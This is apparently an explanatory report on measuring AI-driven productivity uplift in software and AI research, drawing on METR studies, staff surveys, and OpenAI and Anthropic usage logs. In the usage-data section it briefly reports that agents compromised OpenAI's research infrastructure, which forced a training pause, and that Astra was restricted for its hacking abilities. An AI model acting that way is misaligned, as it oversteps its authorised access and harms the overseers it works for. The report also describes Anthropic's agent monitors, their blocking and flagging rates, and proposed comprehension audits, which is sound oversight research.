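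They estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to fix each one, or 26 minutes for those that had passed the tests. The original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours (78 minutes) per task. If someone spent 10 minutes prompting, 15 reviewing and 26 on repairs, the speed uplift would be 78/51, or about 1.5x. An analyst who considered the work finished once the tests passed would leave out the repair time and get 78/25, or 3.1x.

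These repair times are very rough estimates, because only four of the reviewed pull requests had passed the tests and the people estimating the times had not written the original code. Most of the four lacked adequate tests of their own, documentation or correct formatting, which matter more in large shared projects than in a researcher's one-off experiment.

METR later ran a larger check, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), in which four maintainers of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without being told which were by AI. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to grade fixes to real software problems.

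The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. They rejected changes for poor style, for breaking other parts of the program, or for failing to solve the problem.

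The newest model in the check was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which later models have surpassed, and code quality had already been improving across the models tested. The agents also had only one attempt and could not respond to a reviewer. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* cites research which found that projects accepted 83.8% of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code in ordinary use. But a person had chosen to submit each of those and could correct it first, so a high merge rate may reflect a lot of human repair. An analyst would have to look for that repair in the author's logs and in the commits made during review.

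## What developers report about their own time

Version control records show that a team merged a change, but not whether anybody needed it. They also don't record the meeting where someone proposed the change or the hour a researcher spent thinking about it. Developers can report all of these in a survey. The survey can also include a question about how long the work would have taken without AI, although developers may not know the answer. Those in METR's early 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

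AI companies and evaluators still use surveys, partly because they are cheap and easy to run inside a company. Surveys can also reveal behaviour that leaves no record. For example, METR learned by asking developers that they were holding back tasks from its second trial. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes the views of employees, managers and leaders as one of the best current sources on uplift at AI companies, especially for models that outsiders can't use.

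### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. They averaged 12 years of programming experience but only seven months with coding agents. METR found them through GitHub, university and conference directories, social media, and its staff's contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. Those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI, so the results may not hold for technical workers in general.

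One question asked about speed, meaning how much longer tasks would take without AI. Three others asked about value, which METR defined as what respondents, their teams or their leadership would find valuable:

- How many months would you have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- How many copies of you, with the same skills but no AI, would your team need to hire to replace you?
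- What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI?

Someone who answers two months to the first question should answer about a half to the last. They should probably also ask for more than two copies, because people working in parallel have to coordinate. But METR found a meaningful discrepancy between the months and the fractions, and the number of copies wasn't clearly higher than the number of months. I suspect many respondents had a general impression of how much AI helped and turned it into whatever number each question required.

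The median speed uplift was 3x, compared with 1.4x to 2x for value. METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median respondent recalled an uplift of 1.3x for March 2025, reported 2x for March 2026 and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. The 1.3x is similar to the uplift that developers in METR's first trial wrongly believed they had at about that time. The survey respondents were different people, and AI may have helped them more, but their agreement with the earlier group is not evidence that they were right.

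METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR suggests that staff know about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, and may have corrected their answers by about the right amount or overcorrected. It also suggests that they may do different kinds of work, or be less able to switch to tasks where AI adds a lot of value. METR leans weakly towards thinking that staff corrected by about the right amount, but nobody measured their true uplift, so the survey can't rule out overcorrection.

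At the other extreme, seven respondents gave answers of 10x or more to at least two value questions. METR could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described results that METR doubted agents could achieve. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought the gain was in quantity rather than value. METR had too little information to assess the remaining two.

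METR also asked what people would give up to keep access to AI for one month, and the median respondent said 29% of their salary. This seems roughly consistent with a large gain in value, but METR considers it weak evidence because most of the benefit goes to employers and because METR had to rely on a language model's estimates of respondents' salaries.

### Writing less code and checking more

*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed professional software engineers about how they spend their time, first in October 2024 and again in April 2025. The first round had 158 eligible participants and the second had 101, and 95 people took part in both. Most used GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT, so the results mainly describe work before coding agents became common.

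Participants rated how much time they spent on six tasks when using AI, from 1 (much less) to 5 (much more). The share who said they spent less time writing code was 80% in the first round and 82% in the second. Only reviewing code averaged above the neutral score of 3, at 3.03 and then 3.15. None of the six ratings changed significantly among people who answered both times, but the balance between the tasks did shift significantly, away from designing, writing and restructuring code and towards reviewing, testing and debugging it.

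Vella and Blincoe had expected more people to report extra reviewing and testing. They suggest that engineers may not think of checking an AI suggestion as "code review" or "testing". They propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing AI, evaluating its output and correcting its mistakes. Their explanation seems likely to me, since the scale also had no category for prompting or waiting. A questionnaire that lists only traditional tasks can miss much of the time AI adds.

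The ratings also can't be converted into minutes. Suppose an engineer used to spend four hours a day writing code and 30 minutes reviewing it, and now spends two hours writing and one hour reviewing. That is 90 minutes less on the two tasks combined, but the engineer might answer "much less" for writing and "much more" for reviewing, as if the two changes cancelled out.

In both rounds, 84% of participants said AI had improved their productivity. Among those who answered twice, the share who said AI had worsened their concentration, mental effort or feedback during work rose from 14% to 27%. Changes in these ratings were not significantly related to changes in perceived productivity. People may judge their productivity mainly by how much they produce, even when supervising the AI becomes more tiring.

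### Surveys of Anthropic's staff

Anthropic has repeatedly asked its employees how much its models help them:

| Survey | Respondents | Reported productivity |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5x |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Fewer than 20 staff | Median 2x, mean above 3x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 staff | Median 2x, mean 2.5x |
| Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 130 research staff | Median about 4x |

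In the August 2025 survey, Anthropic employees said they used Claude in 60% of their work and that it raised their productivity by 50%. The questionnaire began by asking for the respondent's name, which may have discouraged employees from saying the company's product didn't help them. Respondents also had to recall how much they had used AI a year earlier.

Anthropic reported the next two surveys in system cards, the documents it publishes about new models' abilities and safety. *wunan's shortform* quotes the Opus 4.5 results, which came from heavy users, alongside a comment that the figures are probably inflated. In the Opus 4.6 system card, individual answers ranged from a 30% to a 700% gain, or 1.3x to 8x. With only 16 respondents, one or two people can change the mean a lot.

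The best-known result is from March 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the median respondent estimated they produced about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway.

That last condition makes a big difference. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce a class of errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. If this had been the engineer's whole output for the month, the speed uplift would have been 48x. But Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to it for four years, so the work wouldn't count under the poll's condition. It's unclear whether respondents applied the condition carefully, particularly as METR describes the survey as a poll on Slack, the company's workplace chat.

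The surveys behind the increase from 1.5x to 4x covered different people and may have worded the question differently, so the increase isn't a reliable trend. Anthropic expects that the true uplift in March was "somewhat lower" than 4x, but doesn't give a corrected figure. The Decoder reports that the company cited METR's research on how developers overestimate their gains. Still, Anthropic finds the overall claim plausible and says that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster with AI.

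### METR's objections

Anthropic used one of these surveys, the 16-person Opus 4.6 survey, as a main piece of evidence that the model couldn't automate AI research. The most important question asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the surrounding software. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objects that the lowest available answer was a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who all thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answers as sixteen who thought it was zero.

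The survey's framing could also have influenced the answers. Its title named the safety level at issue, and its introduction said the results would be used to help decide whether the model had reached it. A table with the crucial question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". When five people gave answers that implied a higher risk, Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. METR had no particular reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but it noted that people may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. In its original review, METR also objected that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

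METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but relied on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option to give any percentage.

Only some of these objections apply to the 4x poll, which had 130 respondents and asked a different question. METR thought the framing of the Opus 4.6 survey would make the model look less capable, whereas people usually worry that productivity surveys make AI look more useful. Calibration, meaning how closely people's estimates match reality, is a problem for both. If most employees overestimate their uplift, asking 130 of them instead of 16 reduces the random error but doesn't correct the overestimate.

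### What a true 4x would imply

In its post, Redwood asks what Anthropic meant by 4x. The strongest interpretation is a serial uplift of 4x, as if every employee did everything four times faster. A weaker interpretation is that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, which could be true even if much of that work had little value.

Under the strong interpretation, Redwood estimates that AI research would go about 2.15x as fast. It attributes two thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, which don't speed up just because researchers do. Overall progress would therefore be about 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or roughly 1.75x its pace without AI assistance. The author thought this very unlikely, and said that believing it would cut their median forecast for an automated coder from four years away to 1.3 years.

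Redwood's own guess, made with low confidence, was a serial uplift of about 1.55x, which the same formula converts to a speed-up in overall progress of around 18%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated a total speed-up of 15–20% in a podcast interview in February 2026, before the Mythos poll. A jump from there to 1.75x within weeks would have been remarkable.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take about ten times the observed uplift. If the observed uplift was 4x, that means an uplift of 40x, whereas Redwood's formula gives only 5.3x. Either Anthropic has a very different model of how research works, or its 4x isn't a serial uplift.

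Evidence from later in 2026 weakens the argument that progress was too slow for a 4x uplift. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as about 1.3x to 3x. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, and that the estimated speedup falls to 1.4x when it includes models from other companies.

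If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it has raised the pace to 1.8x, and Redwood's formula implies a serial uplift of about 4.2x. A pace of 1.4x would imply an uplift of only about 2x. Both figures are for October, when Anthropic had better models than in March, so staff may have been wrong about 4x in March even if it was about right by the autumn. The figures also treat everything AI contributed as if it had made researchers faster. METR's investigation drew partly on employee surveys and interviews with about 15 staff, so it wasn't a fully independent check on what employees believe.

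### Calibrating self-reports

People are much better at reporting how long a task took than how long it would have taken without AI. When asked just after finishing a change, Meta's engineers reported times only slightly above those computed from logs. In METR's first trial, reported times and video recordings gave almost the same slowdown. Memory is less reliable over longer periods. Programmers in the WatchDog study thought they spent half their time on tests, but the log showed about a quarter.

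A diary study could ask researchers about short periods of time. Software would interrupt them at random moments and ask whether they were prompting, waiting, checking output or thinking about an experiment. If 20 researchers answered eight times a day for ten working days, there would be 1,600 answers. The estimate for an activity that took up 10% of their time would have a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, or somewhat more because answers from the same person tend to be similar. A diary would include time at a whiteboard, which code editors don't record. However, the interruptions might slow people down, and the diary wouldn't help them imagine a day without AI.

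A company could also ask about specific logged tasks, using an automatic prompt when a developer finishes a change. The prompt would ask how long the change would have taken without AI and whether the developer would have made it at all. The log already records the attended time, so the developer has to estimate only what would have happened without AI. The company could then test those estimates by having developers forecast how long new tasks would take without AI and randomly assigning some of the tasks to be done that way.

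Very few studies have compared self-reported uplift with measured uplift, and METR knows of only one, its own first trial, that collected survey and field experiment results from the same people on the same measure. Developers in that trial thought AI had cut their time by 20% when it had added 19%, so they overstated their speed by a factor of 1.19/0.8, or about 1.5. In principle, dividing other self-reports by that factor would correct them, turning a reported uplift of 4x into 2.7x and 2x into 1.3x. But the factor comes from 16 developers using early 2025 tools, and nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same as AI has improved.

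Published surveys tend to show larger gains than field experiments. METR notes that most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys came later, when AI was considerably better, so some of the gap may reflect a real difference in gains.

METR's pilot on a fixed research task could provide a newer check on self-reports. METR measured a speedup of about 1.8x from switching from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Fable 5. Suppose METR also asked participants how much faster they were than without AI, and the answers averaged 2x with the older model and 5x with the newer one. Those answers would imply a speedup of 2.5x between the models, about 40% higher than the measured one. Like the test of an LLM judge, this check would miss any exaggeration that inflated both groups' answers by the same factor.

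METR and Redwood also disagree about whom to survey. METR recommends managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the value of someone's work more objectively than the person doing it. Redwood prefers employees who understand the different definitions of uplift and have thought about AI forecasting, even if they aren't representative. METR also wants to survey the same people repeatedly, so that it can compare this year's forecast of 2.5x with what they report in 2027. If the two match, the answers are consistent but could still be too high in both years.

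## Usage data from inside AI laboratories

Most of the logs described so far come from ordinary software developers, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also published figures from the records of their own research staff. These figures measure inputs to research, such as computing power or hours of agent time; activity by people and agents, such as merging code or running experiments; and research results, which are new findings or better models. Faster AI research means faster results, but software mostly logs inputs and activity.

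### Agent use at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers the company's whole research organisation. OpenAI counts everyone in it as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The figures include most, but not all, of their agent use.

| Measure | Level in mid-August 2026 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher's agent use | More than $600 a day | Input |
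| 90th percentile of agent use | More than $7,000 a day | Input |
| Total agent running time | 3.1 workdays per human workday | Input |
| Researchers running four or more agents at once | Rising | Input |
| Experiments per active experimenter | Highest since tracking began in January 2025 | Activity |
| Requests for technical help from colleagues | Falling | Activity |

The dollar figures value agent use at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. They don't measure OpenAI's costs or the value of the work, and they depend on which model people use. A researcher whose agents write the same amount of text each day would go from $200 to $600 of daily use by switching to a model that costs three times as much. Willison describes a chart in which the median rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 in late August, and guesses that access to a new model caused the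 jump. Researchers may have trusted the new model with more work because it was better, but a higher price could also explain part of the rise.

Use is uneven. The top tenth of users each spend more than $7,000 a day, which alone adds at least $700 to the organisation-wide daily average. An average would therefore mostly reflect use by the heaviest users.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* puts agent running time at 24.8 hours per eight-hour human workday, but warns that this doesn't establish a 3.1x gain in productivity. About three agents running throughout the workday would reach that total, and a single agent running around the clock would almost reach it. Running time also rises if agents get slower, or if one monitors a training run overnight. Before June, total agent running time was still below total human working time, so the ratio more than tripled in under three months.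 OpenAI doesn't claim a comparable rise in research output.

OpenAI measures concurrent use by each researcher's daily peak and includes subagents, which are agents that other agents start. If a researcher runs one agent for eight hours and it runs three subagents at once for five minutes, the peak is four but the average is 1.03. METR's transcript study used averages, so its figures are not comparable with OpenAI's.

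### Experiments and requests for help

The number of experiments is closer to research output than agent-hours are, but a rise in experiments per active experimenter is hard to interpret. OpenAI notes that the rise at OpenAI coincided with both greater use of Codex and a large increase in available compute. If researchers had been waiting for compute, the increase would have let them run more experiments even without AI. Comparing teams that had similar compute but adopted agents at different times could help separate the two causes.

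The number of experiments per active experimenter also depends on how many people run experiments. Suppose 100 people each run ten experiments a month, and agents then make it easy for 50 infrastructure engineers to run two each. The total rises from 1,000 to 1,100, but experiments per active experimenter fall from 10 to 7.3. The ratio could also rise because occasional experimenters stopped running experiments.

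A count of experiments also doesn't distinguish them by purpose. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) on its latest models for two weeks. Until August 6, most of the computing power for reinforcement learning experiments with its Astra models went to testing safety and security changes. This work was useful, but an experiment that checks whether a repaired system runs properly is not evidence of faster progress towards better models.

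Total compute allocation can stay nearly constant even when there is a large change in what researchers are able to study. On August 7, OpenAI further restricted work on Astra because of the model's possible hacking abilities. In the following week, the compute allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that the other models had been allocated about 2.9 times as much compute as Astra-class models, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

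The decline in requests for help may be the most informative of OpenAI's activity figures. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main technical support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-staffed channel where requests rose to offset the drop. An employee quoted in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar change, with people taking small requests to Claude instead of to each other.

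If agents caused the decline in questions to colleagues, they saved those colleagues time, which a log of the researcher's own attended time would not include. A team that answers 20 fewer questions a day, at 15 minutes each, saves five hours a day. Better documentation or more reliable infrastructure could also have reduced the number of questions, and the agent's answers might be worse than a colleague's. But the number of experiments was rising, so researchers probably had more occasions to ask for help.

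### Which phases of research agents serve

To see what researchers use agents for, OpenAI sorted agent output using Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O*NET is a database that describes the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs, but its entries are too broad to track the automation of AI research. One task for computer scientists is analysing problems to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's list sorts narrower tasks into six phases:

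| Phase | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue and where to put resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, and serving models to users |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployments and other people's research |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status and decisions |

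Each phase has subcategories. For example, "run" includes watching training runs for problems, keeping large groups of chips working, and keeping models available to users. Epoch AI split a task in two if AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. It also separated tasks that require research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them.

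Epoch AI had suggested that companies could classify their usage logs this way. OpenAI did so by counting tokens, the chunks of text that a model processes. In January, agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August, their output had grown in every category, notably in technical help and monitoring runs. Agents did the least work in the "decide" phase, and high-level planning remained a very small fraction of their output.

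Token counts are a poor measure of how much agents contribute to a decision. An agent might write 20,000 tokens of code for an experiment and then 200 tokens of advice on whether to scale it up. Planning would be about 1% of the output even if the researcher followed the advice every time. Planning's small share of tokens is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, but confirming that statement would require a record of who proposed and who made each decision.

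Epoch AI calls the taxonomy a first attempt based on a literature review and brainstorming, and wants researchers to correct it. AI might also make some tasks unnecessary instead of doing them. For example, if agents can share findings directly, nobody may need to write a memo summarising them, and a low score for automated memo-writing would then be misleading.

### Task success and interventions

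OpenAI also measured how often agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It took a random 2% of conversations from January to July 2026, used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose over the period in several of these groups.

The success rates exclude conversations whose outcome was uncertain, which could make a large difference. Suppose 50 of 100 conversations clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain. The reported success rate would be 50/70, or 71%, but the true rate could be from 50% to 80%. OpenAI's graph also omits points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. With 50 sessions, a success rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so small monthly changes for the rarer, longer tasks may be due to chance.

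Agents still needed a lot of steering. In the most recent six months, someone corrected or redirected the agent at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

A count of interventions can't replace a measure of time. Suppose a task would take six hours by hand, and the agent succeeds after one intervention. If the researcher notices the problem at once and spends 20 minutes on the task in total, the speed uplift is 18x. If finding the problem takes most of an hour and the total is 90 minutes, the uplift is 4x. Another researcher might spend an hour checking the output and find nothing wrong, and the count would be zero.

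Fewer interventions can also mean that researchers have stopped reading the agent's code and are missing its faults. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) object that the intervention rate can't distinguish a researcher who understands the code from one who only reacts to its results and failures.

Anthropic reports that its staff have been correcting, redirecting and taking over from Claude less often for a year. It used Claude to grade Claude Code sessions, and the success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic counted a session as successful only if Claude clearly succeeded without needing corrections, whereas OpenAI also counts tasks in which people intervened. If agents complete 80 of 100 tasks and 45 of those need corrections, the success rate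 is 80% by OpenAI's definition and 35% by Anthropic's. Anthropic acknowledges that the mix of tasks can also change from month to month.

### Code at Anthropic

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the lines Anthropic merged into its production code. Before the company previewed Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The difference matters for measuring research because a researcher may write a lot of experimental code that never reaches production.

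Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative. Its software misses some of Claude's code, and some of the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude come from other automatic tools rather than people.

Anthropic also found that the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere in the same article, it uses 2021–2025 as the baseline. The baseline matters because output was flat until 2024 and started rising in 2025. If output doubled in 2025, the five-year average would be 1.2 times the 2024 level, and eight times that average would be 9.6 times the 2024 level.

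The article doesn't define who counts as an engineer or contributor, and the definition could change the result considerably. Suppose 100 engineers each merged 100 lines a day before AI. With AI, they each merge 700, and 50 researchers who previously merged nothing each merge 200, for a total of 80,000 lines a day. Dividing by the 100 engineers gives 800 lines each, or 8 times the earlier rate, while dividing by all 150 contributors gives 533, or 5.3 times the earlier rate.

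Anthropic's two main figures also imply an unlikely amount of handwritten code. If the typical engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times the engineer's entire 2024 output. Engineers probably aren't writing that much more by hand, because Anthropic describes them as directing and reviewing code instead of typing it. Probably either Claude's true share is well above 80%, or automatic tools are producing much more code than they used to. A 90% share would leave 0.8 times the 2024 output.

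Both figures measure activity. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Estimating researcher uplift from code volume requires assumptions about how much of research is coding and how useful the extra code is.

### Who proposed the better next step

Anthropic also used its session logs to test Claude's research judgement. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each of 129 sessions, it found a moment when the researcher pursued a direction that took the work off course. It showed Claude models the session up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

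Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, from April 2026, did so 64% of the time. Each figure is based on 129 moments and has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when a person had made a poor choice, so these percentages don't show that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff. Suppose a researcher has to pick between two reasonable options, one of which will turn out to be better. If the comparison includes only moments when the researcher picked the worse option, a coin flip will do as well as the researcher half the time and better the other half. Real investigations offer many more bad options than this, so scoring 64% takes more skill than flipping a coin, but a score above 50% on selected mistakes isn't evidence of superior judgement.

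As a check, Anthropic ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The overall rate therefore depends on how often researchers go wrong. If 10% of moments were like the first set and 90% like the second, Mythos Preview would win about 0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20% = 24% of the time. To win half the time, it would need about 68% of moments to be like the first set.

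The improvement from 51% to 64% is more useful because both models were tested on the same moments. Anthropic presents it as an early sign that models are getting better at such choices. However, the test measures ability, not how much time Claude saved. Nobody carried out the suggestions, and the judge was another Claude, which might prefer the kinds of suggestions Claude makes.

An experiment Anthropic published in April 2026 comes closer to measuring a research result. The problem was whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. Claude agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules,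 and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Anthropic doesn't report how long people spent setting up the project and checking the results.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes regularly measuring how much AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its compute.

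Anthropic used Epoch AI's rating scale, which runs from 0, where people don't use AI for a task, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of the work under close direction. At level 4, it "leads" by completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the output.

The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude instance assigned the ratings. By August, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least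 a collaborator on over 90% of the work measured, but wasn't fully autonomous on any of it.

The rise from 1% to 26% may exaggerate how sudden the underlying change was. If a quarter of all tasks moved from level 3 to level 4, the share that Claude leads would rise by 25 percentage points, while the average rating would rise by only 0.25. A task can also move from level 3 to level 4 without saving people any time if they spend longer approving the output. The index therefore measures who does the work rather than how much faster it gets done.

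According to IT之家, agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and a monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 before the agent could act. A second system checks completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50 go to human reviewers. At 20 minutes per transcript, those reviews would take about 17 hours a week across the entire company. Researchers presumably do most of the human checking when they look at their own agents' work, which these figures don't include.

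### Minutes that the logs could yield

Neither OpenAI's September publication nor Anthropic's June article reports how many minutes people spend prompting, waiting, verifying and fixing. The omission is striking in Anthropic's article, which describes human code review as a new bottleneck. OpenAI's November follow-up, a second *Research acceleration* (2026), has sections on how researchers allocate their time and on agent use relative to labour costs. An analyst calculating speed uplift from a breakdown of researchers' time would also need to separate the time spent prompting, waiting, verifying and fixing, and link each to particular tasks.

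The companies could estimate much of this from records they already have. OpenAI needed to know when agents started and stopped to calculate running time and concurrency, and its classifier needed the content of conversations to identify interventions. Anthropic has already used Claude Code logs to calculate how long the agent runs each week for people outside the company.

| Kind of time | What agent logs can show | What remains uncertain |
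|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Text of each message and when the person sent it | When the person started thinking or typing |
| Waiting | Start and end of each agent run | Whether the person waited or did other work |
| Verifying | Time from the agent's output to the next message | Whether the person was reading the output |
| Fixing | Messages that ask for corrections | Time spent finding faults or editing code by hand |

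Waiting time is hard to measure, even though it has the most precise timestamps. The 24.8 agent-hours per workday can't all be waiting time, since a person works only eight hours. An analyst could set an upper limit by counting the working time when at least one agent was running and the researcher was sending no messages, but the researcher might have spent all of that time reading papers.

Time spent prompting is hard to separate from time spent verifying without a record of typing. Suppose an agent finishes at 10:00 and the researcher sends an 80-word correction at 10:12. At 40 words a minute, the message took two minutes to type. The researcher could have spent the other ten minutes checking the output, deciding what to ask for, instructing another agent or taking a break. Records of the files the researcher opened and the tests they ran would help distinguish these activities, and version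 control could show edits to the agent's code.

A company could publish these estimates as ranges based on several idle cutoffs and check them against screen recordings from a few volunteers. This would give outsiders a much better estimate of attended time than running hours or token counts do.

### Measurements without agreed thresholds

Even with accurate figures, it isn't obvious what level should cause concern. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has proposed values of these usage measures that would trigger limits on development. A rule requiring a minimum intervention rate, for example, could penalise a company for building more reliable agents, or encourage staff to make pointless corrections. In a survey of AI researchers that Bodkin and colleagues cite, one respondent argued that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it tracks the danger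 it is meant to prevent.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a test of understanding instead. Outside auditors would choose pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. A failed audit would pause any release that depended on that work. If people failed to understand a quarter of all contributions, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of those. No AI company has tried this yet, and Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading rules as immature.

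Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for acceleration at a doubling of progress, not at a level of usage. Cotra explains that Anthropic can either observe or expect the doubling, which must plausibly come from AI automating research, not from growth in compute or other inputs. Usage data can't show whether progress has doubled, but it can help identify the cause, because AI is a more plausible explanation for faster progress if researchers use it heavily.

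A threshold for progress is also hard to apply. In August 2026, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. Cotra reports that Anthropic stated in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic has already crossed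 it.

For its separate assessment of acceleration at Anthropic, METR spent 11 weeks reviewing surveys, interviews, and data on model performance, training compute and staffing. Lorica reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration, but that its estimates ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems.

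Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators could calculate attended time from raw transcripts and publish only the totals, which would reveal much less about unreleased research than the transcripts would.

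## From saved researcher time to faster AI progress

Even an exact measure of how much faster a company's researchers code with AI would not show how much faster its models improve, because researchers also read, plan and attend meetings, and their experiments need computing power. An analyst can model how these inputs combine, or estimate AI's contribution by working backwards from the progress observed.

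### Spreading a speedup over the whole day

Suppose AI makes coding four times as fast and speeds up nothing else, and a researcher spends four hours of an eight-hour day coding. If the researcher already uses AI during those four hours, the coding would have taken 16 hours without it and the whole day's work 20, so the uplift is 20/8, or 2.5x. If the four hours are how long the coding took before AI, the coding now takes one hour and the whole day's work five, so the uplift is 8/5, or 1.6x.

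If g is the coding speedup, s is coding's share of the time with AI, and b is its share of the time before AI, then:

uplift = s × g + (1 − s)

uplift = 1 / (b/g + 1 − b)

Both formulas give the same answer when each is used with the correct share. In the 1.6x case, coding takes one of the five remaining hours, so s is 20%, and 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 is also 1.6. An analyst who used that 20% from a current log as b would get only 1.18x.

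If coding took half of researchers' time before AI, even instant coding could only double the speed of the old work, because the other half would take as long as before. But researchers will fill the hours they save, and the new mix of work may contain much more code. The gain in value then falls between the speedup on the old mix and the speedup on the new one, as in METR's example of documents and pull requests. If value is the square root of the amount of code times the amount of other work, the gain is 2x.

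### From code to researcher uplift

In July 2026, Kwa tried to estimate researcher uplift from output instead of minutes, using Anthropic's figure of eight times as much merged code per person. The calculation needs a production function, an equation that gives total output from the amount of each input. In the simplest standard one, called Cobb-Douglas:

research output = code^b × other work^(1 − b)

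If AI multiplies the amount of code by M and leaves the amount of other work unchanged, the researcher uplift U is:

U = M^b

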